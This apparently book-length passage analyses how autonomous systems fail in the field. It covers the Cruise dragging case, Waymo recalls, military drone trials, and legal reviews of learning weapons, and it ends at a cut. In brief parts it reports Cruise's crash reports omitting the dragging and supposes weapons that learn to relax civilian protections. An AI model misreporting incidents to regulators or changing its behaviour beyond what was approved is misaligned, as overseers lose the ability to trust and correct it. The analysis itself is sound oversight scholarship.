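Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when a human driver struck a pedestrian on 2 October 2023 and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then classified the collision as a side impact, for which the rule was to pull over. The car did so, dragging her about six metres underneath it.

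Pulling over is usually sensible, because a stopped car blocks traffic, and San Francisco officials had complained about that. It became dangerous when a perception error triggered it at the wrong moment. A test with a dummy under the car could have revealed the danger if anyone had thought to combine the two collisions. Waiting for the danger to show up on public roads was a poor alternative, because such collisions are rare. Cruise later estimated that, without a repair, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, so the chance of seeing one by then was between 5% and 39%.

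Cruise's staff saw the recording within hours. They met the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day, and the DMV later said Cruise had not shown or mentioned the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that employees had meant the video to inform officials of the dragging, that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it, and that nobody described the dragging aloud. The firm criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

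The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and changed how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it paid a $1.5 million penalty for crash reports that omitted the dragging and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. Engineers had corrected the software within weeks, but Cruise never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, and nobody found out whether the correction would have worked.

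### School buses

Drivers in the United States must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In September 2025 some Waymo cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on. The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety.

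Waymo's software had long contained features that kept its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new way of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting beside a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. The older features had not caused this before the update. This is the clearest documented case on public roads of an update that created an emergent fault.

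Waymo found its first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. A television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of the problem that month, and the regulator opened an investigation in response (Michigan Public, 2025). Waymo's engineers traced the cause in October, after they saw that their cars were passing buses more often. The company installed a repair in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December.

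The Austin school district had documented 19 violations by then. Waymo refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the company tested its software with real buses in Austin that December. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations.

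One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. A perfect repair to the August software would not have prevented the error, because the car's behaviour now depended on a remote worker.

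A staged encounter with a real bus could have revealed the software fault before release if the bus stood still long enough for the car to calculate that the bus was blocking the way. Catching the remote assistant's error would have required testing the car and the assistant together. In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of the recall because most of the reported incidents had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The first repair evidently did not end the violations. It is unclear whether the later changes did, since the number of citations also depends on who is watching for violations.

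### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electricity substation in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped at dark intersections and blocked streets, and the company suspended its service. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics, reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes.

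Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. The company had introduced these checks when its fleet was small. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the assistants fell behind.

This can happen abruptly, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute, and each car sends one request for every eight minutes it drives among dark signals. The assistants can keep 320 cars moving. A fleet of 200 gets prompt answers, but in a fleet of 800, about 480 cars are waiting at any moment, each for about 12 minutes, and adding more cars only lengthens the queue.

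A single car tested at one dark signal would pass, but engineers could have found the problem without a power cut by simulating a citywide flood of requests to the assistance centre. Waymo said it would send its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections with fewer checks, and would revise its emergency procedures. These changes have not had a public test comparable to the power cut. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's later troubles, but that disruption may have had a different cause.

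### Freeways and floods

Waymo knew before it offered freeway rides to the public that freeways would bring different hazards. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a software director at the company named higher speeds, construction and police activity, all of which featured in later events.

The first event in Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), occurred on 11 April 2026, five months after the launch, when a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, because the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other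 hazards.

All thirteen incursions happened on three days because cars with the same software met the same closures, and there had been little warning in the five quiet months before. Tests on a closed track could have reproduced a row of cones, but perhaps not the combination of cones, fast traffic and other hazards that led the cars to drive through the gaps.

Waymo stopped freeway service again on 19 May. It began installing new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. The software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight and slowed the car when it might be in one. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

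The DMV responded on 11 November by banning Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo then withdrew from freeways in other states as well. It filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The June repair had failed, although no collision or injury resulted.

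A second recall filed that day followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November.

Sometimes Waymo could restrict its cars faster than it could repair them. On 20 April 2026 an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down, but still drove in. The same day Waymo barred its cars from places and weather with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It recalled 3,791 vehicles while it developed a permanent remedy. The restriction was incomplete, and in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

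In another open case, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. HeadTopics reported that the car was travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school while parents were dropping off children, which a test of compliance with the speed limit would not show.

### What reporting and recalls contributed

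Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Researchers therefore have a record that the companies cannot select for themselves, but the order does not require companies to report mileage. IIHS identified 50 Cruise crashes that people would probably have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published its driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, a method that covers every company but cannot show how often any company's cars crash.

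Crash reports would also have missed the school bus and freeway faults, because they caused no collisions. Waymo's own monitoring found some cases, while bus cameras, a television station and a driver's video exposed others. Requiring companies to report serious traffic violations, along with the miles driven, would have given regulators a more dependable warning and let them check whether a repair had reduced the rate of violations.

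Waymo could correct faults faster because it controlled its fleet. It owns the cars, knows which software each one runs and can examine their recordings together. It could therefore notice a rise in bus violations across several cities, install a correction within days of deciding to, and change operating conditions on the day of an incident. The same control also meant that the faulty August release went to the whole fleet.

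Recalls did little to speed up these repairs, since Waymo had finished the school bus update before it filed. But they required the company to give regulators a dated, public account of the cause and the remedy. The regulator could then compare later incidents with the date of the repair, which led to the review of November 2026. The NTSB can investigate more deeply but has no power to enforce its recommendations, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) notes. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, during which Waymo may replace the software many times.

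Rules adopted in April 2026 gave California's DMV a more immediate power to restrict part of a driverless service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The DMV could therefore ban Waymo from freeways but leave it on surface streets, where the evidence of safety is much stronger. In June, Waymo had decided for itself that its cars were ready to return. To end the ban, it must now show the DMV that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

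## Weapons in exercises and in war

Waymo could spot the school bus fault because many of its cars encountered school buses and its engineers could compare the recordings. Weapon developers rarely have such data. They can ask soldiers to play the enemy, but real opponents appear only in war, may use equipment the developers have never seen, and try to make the weapon fail.

Live firing is also expensive. A Switchblade, a US drone that destroys itself when it attacks, costs roughly $100,000, according to Steckler (2026) in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study. To claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 1,000 flights, testers need 3,000 flights without one. If every flight ended in a strike, the drones alone would cost $300 million. Most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, so 3,000 of them would cost less than $3 million.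 Testers can save money by leaving out the explosive and landing the drone, but then they learn little about the last seconds of an attack.

Armed forces often keep failures secret because an enemy could exploit them. Robotaxi companies can study each other's accidents in federal crash reports, but weapon makers have no comparable public record, so one maker can repeat another's mistake.

Few engagements are similar enough to count as repeated trials. The Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 faced far more air traffic than they had trained for. Enemies also adapt to weapons that work, so early success can cause a weapon's success rate to fall within months.

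### What the US directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, sets the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon's testing guidebook still excerpted the directive in September 2025.

The 2023 version requires developers to verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software before fielding it, and to show in realistic developmental and operational tests that it works as expected against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input before continuing. Its designers must also minimise failures that could lead to an unintended attack.

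Most weapons that choose their own targets need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missile attack. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

After initial operational testing, every further change requires new tests to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers run regression tests on the software. They also look for new operating states, such as a new way of searching for targets, and test each one. This procedure works better for written rules than for learned components, because retraining can change which images a drone identifies as tanks without changing its list of operating states. Testers would have to rely on the regression tests to find that change.

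The military services test their own weapons, and DOT&E, an office independent of them, oversees the operational tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46. He said a review had found redundant functions and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The order did not change the law, which, as Steckler notes, requires field tests "under realistic combat conditions", but it left fewer people to judge whether a test was realistic.

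### From simulator to fighter aircraft

In August 2020 the research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winner, which Heron Systems had trained by trial and error, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five simulated fights. The program had two advantages that it would not have had in a real exercise. The simulator told it exactly where its opponent was, and it was allowed to make head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide. The head-on attacks are an example of an objective gap.

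Engineers then put learned controllers into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. In December 2022, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, the controllers flew it for more than 17 hours with simulated weapons against simulated opponents. Pilots on board could take back control. The test team reported no major problems but found some differences from the results in simulation.

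In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The pilots on board the X-62A did not have to take over during the dogfights. Officials declined to say which side won.

Over 21 test flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or almost 5,000 per flight. That total does not separate repairs from planned additions, but it shows how much work remained after the simulations. The changes also limit what the flights can prove. Even with unchanged software, 21 flights without a dangerous failure would support only the claim that such failures occur on fewer than about one flight in seven.

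The flights are good evidence that engineers can safely move a learned controller from simulation to a real fighter if they widen the range of manoeuvres step by step and keep pilots on board. They are much weaker evidence about combat, because the other pilot was a colleague who followed safety rules and neither aircraft fired anything.

### Ten days at Fort Irwin

A field exercise can include an opponent who is free to choose how to act. From 20 to 29 July 2026, nearly 10,000 soldiers from the United States and four allies fought a mock battle at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. They tried out more than 90 technologies, ideas and types of unit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. A resident US regiment played the enemy. Brigadier Karen Peek, who commands a British brigade, said the regiment's freedom to act made the exercise more demanding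 than a scripted simulation.

In October the Wall Street Journal published a critical report on the exercise, and 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026) retells it at length in Chinese. The temperature approached 43 °C. Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not recharge. The sun forced down a drone made by Anduril. Its operator, Sergeant Ramontez Bennett, said that a gust could push it into a hillside, and it lost its signal behind ridges. A second drone, made by Theiss UAV Solutions, took ten minutes to launch after a long wait for its battery to charge. Ukrainian soldiers launch a drone of similar size in less than a minute.

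Anduril confirmed the overheating and said it had tested its drone in hot and cold conditions beforehand. Theiss said its drones usually launch within three minutes, that the ones at Fort Irwin were more than three years old, and that untrained soldiers or another company's radio parts could cause delays.

It is unclear why Anduril's earlier tests missed the problem. Bennett said in DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) that the drone overheated if it hovered for long, so operators had to keep it moving. A chamber test at the right air temperature might miss this if it lacked strong sunlight or if the drone did not hover. Engineers could add both to the test, so if this explains the miss, the fault is ordinary unreliability. Another drone at Fort Irwin had water cooling and worked day and night.

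Other problems could have arisen even if every drone met its specification, and they would have been harder to find without soldiers and a battle. On the first day, scouts carried one drone, its case and 11 batteries up to an observation post and arrived exhausted. After that they took only two batteries, so they could make two flights before recharging instead of eleven. Drone crews could fly only for short periods because they shared the airspace with other aircraft. Operators had to recall a swarm of five small drones when three helicopters carrying senior Army officials entered the same airspace.

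DroneXL (2026) describes an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin in which a unit flew four drones instead of 42 because of battery limits, radio interference and problems generating power. The 18 soldiers who used those four drones still found nearly half of the mortars' targets in an eight-day battle.

The drones had successes in July too. A lieutenant who was down to one armoured vehicle and a few soldiers on foot used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without leaving cover. A Shadow drone stayed connected while the enemy tried to jam it.

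The exercise revealed little about autonomous behaviour, however. According to 凤凰网, soldiers flew the drones for no more than half of their maximum flight time, without full autonomy or help from AI, but DefenseScoop reports that some drones could track targets automatically and that swarm software let one operator fly three drones. In both accounts, people found the targets and decided what to attack. Heat and lost links therefore kept soldiers from reaching the conditions in which the autonomy software might have shown emergent behaviour.

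#### What happened to the lessons

Soldiers repaired some faults themselves. When ground terminals for the Starlink satellite network overheated, they draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over the antennas. In Breaking Defense's *Wet tees on Starlink* (2026), Brigadier General Shane Taylor said the Army should try such fixes before spending "quadruple the cost" on specially built equipment. This is reasonable for an antenna at a camp with ice. But a workaround can hide a fault, much as a safety driver does, because the terminal is recorded as working with no record that a soldier is keeping it cool.

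The Army kept the makers out of the training area to see how soldiers managed without them. This made the trial more realistic but the faults harder to explain. One soldier reported that a drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and that its video was delayed by 30 seconds. Its maker, Teledyne FLIR, called the delay "suspect" and complained that it had very little time to train the operators. Without a recording, nobody can tell whether the drone, the radio link or the soldier caused the delay.

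The Army's test command matched soldiers' complaints with digital records, but it focused on a new command network. Anduril said its drone was connected to that network, but none of the soldiers who spoke to DefenseScoop said their drones were. Observers wrote down what soldiers had learned about the drones and passed it on. The Army was disbanding the cavalry squadron that had learned much of this, and the squadron held its last formation about a week after its commander described the trial to reporters.

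### How Ukraine's units and makers exchange lessons

In Ukraine, drone units report problems directly to makers, often by phone or messaging app, and makers send back new parts and software. Roughly 9,000 drones fly each day, according to the Ukrainian count that Steckler cites, so an important fault soon shows up many times.

Many of the changes are responses to enemy action. Russian jamming cut the radio link between drone and pilot, so units adopted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Some units lowered the resolution of the video their drones transmit to make the drones harder to detect. Makers also added terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for about $300 per drone. Even in Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted both small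 attack drones and fibre-optic ones because they looked crude.

Steckler reports that expensive US systems did badly early in the war, but that some American firms later succeeded with the same method, developing and testing their drones at the front. The Switchblade, by contrast, was unprepared for Russian jamming because of limits in its early testing.

#### Update times

Published figures for the speed of this cycle differ widely. The British government said in June 2025 that Ukrainian drone technology changed every six weeks on average. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that a new weapon works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Officers at Fort Irwin said that technology and tactics were changing almost daily. These statements describe different things (new designs, the enemy's response and soldiers' habits), and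 none includes a method of counting.

Patt's main example was Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell. He said its success rate fell from 70% to 6% within six weeks as Russian forces improved their jamming. The fall is well supported, because the Washington Post, which had seen Ukrainian assessments, also reported a drop to below 10%. But the Post described a decline over months, so the six-week figure is uncertain.

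Updating a drone every few weeks leaves little time to collect evidence about each version, and the enemy can make that evidence outdated even if the drone stays the same. Many units flying the same version can collect more evidence if they pool their records.

#### Hit rates

The best-known figure for the benefit of guidance software comes from a March 2025 report by the think tank CSIS, which found that the software raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. With it, a unit needs fewer than two drones for each one that arrives, instead of between five and ten. Steckler, who cites the figure, adds that the strikes remain imprecise.

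It is plausible that the software helps, because it addresses a common cause of failure, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British institute RUSI reported in February 2025 that 60–80% of small Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their target, depending on the place and the pilot's skill. The remaining 20–40% is about twice the starting rate in the CSIS comparison. That comparison was also not a controlled trial. If commanders give the better drones to their better pilots, some of the improvement is due to the pilots.

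Missing data also make success rates hard to measure. An attack drone destroys itself when it succeeds and often sends nothing when it fails. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Video shows 30 hits and 20 misses, and the unit loses its link to the other 50. It could report a success rate of 60% by counting only the outcomes it saw, or 30% by counting every launch. If guidance software took all the lost drones to their targets, the true rate would be 80%.

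Terminal guidance makes this worse because it matters most after the link has failed and the pilot can no longer see what the drone is doing. If the software then steers the drone towards the wrong vehicle, the pilot sees the same blank screen as after a hit. A second drone overhead can record the result, but the enemy may also jam it or shoot it down, especially where attack drones fail most often.

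Incentives can distort the record too. Since 2024 Ukraine has given units points for hits they can prove on video, and units can exchange the points for equipment. The scheme collects much evidence of successes but gives a busy unit little reason to document failures, such as a drone flying into a tree.

Ukraine's experience is strong evidence that makers can repair common failures quickly when users report them. It is weaker evidence about emergent behaviour in autonomous weapons. Steckler writes that every uncrewed system there still needs at least one human pilot, and the head of The Fourth Law called claims about swarms "overstated" in January 2026.

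### The dispute over pace

Hegseth has told the Pentagon to buy products that are good enough to use now instead of waiting for perfect ones. The Army wants to prioritize buying and fielding several kinds of autonomous system by fiscal 2028, according to *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026). Supporters of this pace argue that users find faults that testers miss, and that soldiers die while approval of a useful weapon is pending.

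Sceptics of lengthy testing can point to the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that the Navy ordered in 2012 to meet an urgent need. It flew a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Even after all that testing, a series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. LUCAS, a cheap US attack drone, was flying in combat less than a year after its maker won a $30 million contract in 2025. LUCAS is a favourable case, however, because its designers copied the Iranian Shahed, which Russia had already used in large numbers.

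Schmidt, Guertin and Robert argue in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that the Pentagon can field software faster than anyone can assess it objectively. Schmidt and Guertin both used to direct the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), so they know the problem well and have a reason to value the office's work. The paper cites a 2024 Defense Science Board finding that the gap between fielding and testing is widening. It adds that when weapons share data, one faulty update can cause failures in systems that nobody changed.

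They want more automated tests and simulation, independent oversight, and rules that let evidence from developmental tests count towards operational ones, rather than a return to the old timetable. But they warn that an unchecked simulator can create false confidence. The F-35 fighter's simulator eventually allowed tests that would have been too dangerous or expensive in the air, but making it credible enough for decisions about combat proved very hard.

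Rushing can also delay a weapon. The developers of THAAD, a US missile defence system, began flight tests in 1995, three years after the contract. The tests failed for years, and the maker, Lockheed, blamed hurried development and poor quality control. The Army did not field the first system until 2008.

The claim that early fielding teaches the most depends on organisations listening to their users. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, describes a programme that paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Crews soon realised that the pairing did not help, and units began deploying without their Shadows. The Army nevertheless kept the programme from 2014 until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Officers won promotion by reporting success and had few ways to report failure. Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing, and the Army was still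 praising the pairing in print months after announcing its end. This is one participant's account, but it shows that an organisation can learn almost nothing from ten years of field use.

People disagree partly because they are comparing different situations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone would save ten soldiers a month in war but has a 20% chance of containing a fault that would kill 30 people before engineers repaired it. Three months of testing would reveal the fault. In war, 30 soldiers would die because of the delay, while fielding the drone at once would kill six people on average. In peacetime, the delay would cause no deaths, so testing first is better. Testing first is also better in war if the fault could instead bring down an airliner with 200 people on board, because fielding the drone at once would then kill 40 people on average.

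Steckler would test expensive aircraft for years but let units try out cheap drones in the field and update them quickly. He opposes deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity. Price is a convenient guide to how much testing a weapon needs, but it is a poor measure of the harm the weapon can do. A $500 drone can attack a friendly vehicle, and if its software chooses targets, every drone running that software can make the same mistake. The limits on early use should depend on what the weapon can attack, whether an operator can stop it, and whether its makers will find out when it fails.

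Some of the learning can happen before fielding. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that operators work with developers early in a programme, when changes are cheapest, and that testers and operators keep revising the measures of performance as ideas about the weapon's use change. It also recommends that contracts require makers to disclose which parts use AI, so that testers do not overlook a learned component, and that the Pentagon supply shared, validated simulation tools. These steps would help with faults that users can recognise, but they would not expose the weapon to a real enemy.

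The US Army found a partial substitute for combat in April and May 2026, when Ukrainian drone teams played the enemy in an exercise in Germany called Combined Resolve. They repeatedly found and "destroyed" American troops and vehicles, and once wiped out an entire armoured brigade, according to US officials quoted by the Wall Street Journal and cited by NDTV. Such exercises rarely use live ammunition, so the crews who lost could change their tactics and try again.

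## Legal review and the people exposed to field trials

An armed force has to decide whether a new weapon is lawful to use before it can learn from using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the treaty's more than 170 member states to review new weapons. During the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of such a weapon, a state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

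### What a weapon review covers

The treaty leaves the procedure to each state. Reviewers have traditionally examined the weapon itself, for example whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. They could leave the rules on attacks to the commander, who must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a drone selects its own targets, its software does part of the commander's work, so reviewers also have to examine how well the software does it.

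Lawyers have not agreed on how reliably an autonomous weapon must identify lawful targets. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker had a "reasonable belief" that the target was lawful, and at least two states require "reasonable certainty". Some lawyers would require a machine to do at least as well as a trained operator, while others would set the threshold according to the consequences of failure. None of these standards is numerical, so a reviewer who learns that a detector mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a military one still has to judge whether that is acceptable.

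Outside observers know of only a handful of states that carry out reviews. One is the United States, which has not joined the treaty but was reviewing weapons before the treaty existed. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded delegates at UN talks in March 2026 that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal duty. The coalition wanted delegates to delete draft wording that presented a list of safeguards as additions to states' legal obligations.

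### Why a single review goes out of date

Kwik notes that states often treat the review as a one-time step just before adoption, although many repeat it at each stage of procurement. One review is usually enough for a rifle, because the rifle soldiers carry ten years later will behave much like the one reviewers tested. Software changes with every update, and a weapon with online learning changes during use. Some lawyers fear that online learning could invalidate a review as soon as soldiers use the weapon. Kwik thinks this fear is often overstated, because small adjustments to the numbers inside a neural network do not fundamentally change its behaviour, but he accepts the underlying concern.

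Australia and the United Kingdom review a weapon again after it is modified, and directive 3000.09 also calls for new approval if the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. But a learned component may change so gradually that nobody can say when a new review is due.

Kwik's main objection is that such rules respond only to a change in the weapon or its surroundings, which he calls a factual transformation. In an epistemic transformation, the weapon stays the same but people learn something new about it. If a fault was in the software from the start, a rule about modifications does not require a new review even after the fault has killed someone. Belgium's procedure comes closer to what Kwik wants, because it requires a new assessment when relevant information appears after the review.

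### Repeated review and assessment during use

Kwik's proposal, Iterative Assessment, has two parts. In the first, Iterative Review, reviewers approve a weapon provisionally, based on what they can reasonably believe at the time. They keep reviewing it after adoption, collect data from its use without waiting for complaints, and revise their approval when the data contradict it. New restrictions take effect immediately.

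Many lawyers read Article 36 as covering only the normal use expected of a weapon at the time of the review, which allows provisional approval. A duty to continue reviewing after adoption is harder to find in the treaty. Kwik concedes this and presents Iterative Review as a change he would like to see in the law.

Reviewers would often respond too slowly to protect people during an operation. The second part, Iterative Assessment in Deployment, therefore assigns tasks to commanders. They use surveillance to find out whom each attack hit, and they share reports with neighbouring units and superiors, which Kwik calls Iterative Awareness. If the reports raise doubts about the weapon, commanders change how they use it, which he calls Proactive Response. They also send their reports back to the reviewers. Makers could help by having each weapon record its inputs and outputs, much as a flight recorder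 does.

NATO's six-phase procedure for choosing and attacking targets already ends with an assessment of the results. Kwik doubts that armed forces do this assessment well, and cites a 2024 study by Hathaway and Khan that found US forces put too few resources into checking the effects of attacks. Most checks establish whether an attack achieved its military aim, and they rarely cover harm to civilians.

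### A drone that misreads local clothing

In Kwik's main example, several platoons fly the same model of drone in one region for a month. The drone had passed reviewers' tests on people in typical regional dress, but the reviewers did not discover that one traditional pattern, seen from a particular angle, makes the software falsely detect a target. The drones kill several civilians in different places.

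The framework could not have prevented the first death. The reviewers had tested carefully, the commander had taken the usual precautions, and no earlier report existed to warn them. Kwik accepts this and aims only to prevent a repeat.

After the first strike, somebody has to notice that the victim was a civilian. Even then, the platoon's commander may blame the death on an isolated malfunction, since military equipment often fails. The framework starts to help once commanders compare reports.

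Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten platoons each average one such accident a month. Each platoon then has a 74% chance of seeing no more than one accident in a given month, so most commanders would not see a pattern. Together, the platoons average an accident about every three days. If they pool their reports, and headquarters restricts the drones two days after the third accident, there will be about 3.7 accidents that month on average instead of ten.

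Headquarters can prevent the second accident only if it acts on a single report. Even then, the second accident has a 49% chance of happening during the two days headquarters takes to respond. Acting on single reports also means restricting weapons after many failures that turn out to be isolated. The result depends heavily on whether soldiers recognise the accidents. If they recognise only half, the third report will arrive on about day 18, after six accidents.

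The commanders still don't know the cause, only that the drones have repeatedly attacked local civilians. Kwik describes three reasonable responses: one commander stops using the drone, another uses it only after surveillance has found no local civilians in the area, and a third uses it only to defend against attacks in places without civilians. A fourth commander guesses that distinctive clothing is the cause and keeps using the drone wherever nobody is wearing it. Kwik calls this unreasonable, although the guess is nearly right, because the reports do not yet support an explanation that narrow. If the cause had been the local style of headgear or the way people carried tools, this rule would not have protected anyone.

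Engineers may later identify the pattern and the angle. Kwik does not expect reviewers to ban the drone for a fault this rare, but they could forbid its use in regions where people wear such patterns.

Kwik would be stricter with the targeting software in his other example, which traded accuracy for speed when officers typed urgent questions. Officers should suspend it as soon as they learn that it has been approving civilians as targets. If engineers then find the cause and issue a list of words to avoid, the software might work well, but it can evidently infer a user's mood and might react to anger or desperation in other ways. Kwik therefore thinks it prudent to retire the software and test how it responds to a range of emotions. This seems right when a failure reveals a general ability whose other effects nobody has examined. The drone's failure was narrower, so restricting where it is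 used could deal with it.

### What the framework leaves open

Kwik presents the framework as non-binding best practice. Applying it would require staff, communication networks and surveillance aircraft that commanders want for other purposes, and poorer states might be unable to afford it. He also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and have already met their duties to test, review and take precautions.

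On Kwik's account, a commander who did not know about a risk lacks the guilty mind that a criminal conviction requires, even if the information was available in principle. That defence is lost if the commander reads reports of the risk and continues anyway, so someone who wanted to avoid blame would have a reason not to collect them. A voluntary framework does little to remove that incentive, but a duty to investigate every suspected civilian death would make it harder to remain ignorant.

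### Weapons that learn between reviews

Kwik's drone never changed, but weapons that use online learning can change during use. This raises a further legal problem, because Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from reaching the battlefield. If a drone learns a new way to attack on Monday and reviewers don't examine it until Friday, it will have used an unapproved method for four days.

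On a stricter view than Kwik's, reviews in the field are lawful only within limits that depend on the legal risk of what the weapon can learn. Each review must cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next review. Reviewers must therefore set their schedule with the engineers who control the learning.

Suppose a drone drops its bomb from a height of 50 metres and can learn to fly higher to avoid ground fire. Higher drops are less accurate, and reviewers find the danger to bystanders acceptable only up to 80 metres. If engineers limit the increase in drop height to 5 metres a week, the drone needs at least six weeks to reach 80 metres, so the next review is due within that time. Without a limit, no review schedule can guarantee that the drone is checked before it exceeds 80 metres.

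Not every change needs a review. Supporters of the stricter view would allow a weapon to learn without a new review if it is getting better at a task that reviewers have already approved, such as aiming ahead of a moving vehicle, and if the learning cannot increase the risk of an unlawful act. Under this condition, a system could learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but not to relax a rule that protects them or to fire closer to them because this destroyed more targets, even if its goal stayed the same.

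This approach is sound in principle but hard to carry out. Five hundred drones that learn separately may need 500 reviews, and reviewers may be unable to reach the drones during a battle. The approach also requires engineers to predict how a learned component could change, even though they often cannot explain its current behaviour.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Kwik wants reviewers to respond to what they learn once a weapon is in use. The stricter view allows this, but it does not allow a state to let a weapon learn freely on the promise of a later review. Neither approach would have prevented the first death in the clothing example, because the reviewers had good reason to believe the drone was safe and the drone learned nothing after the review.

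### Freezing the learned component

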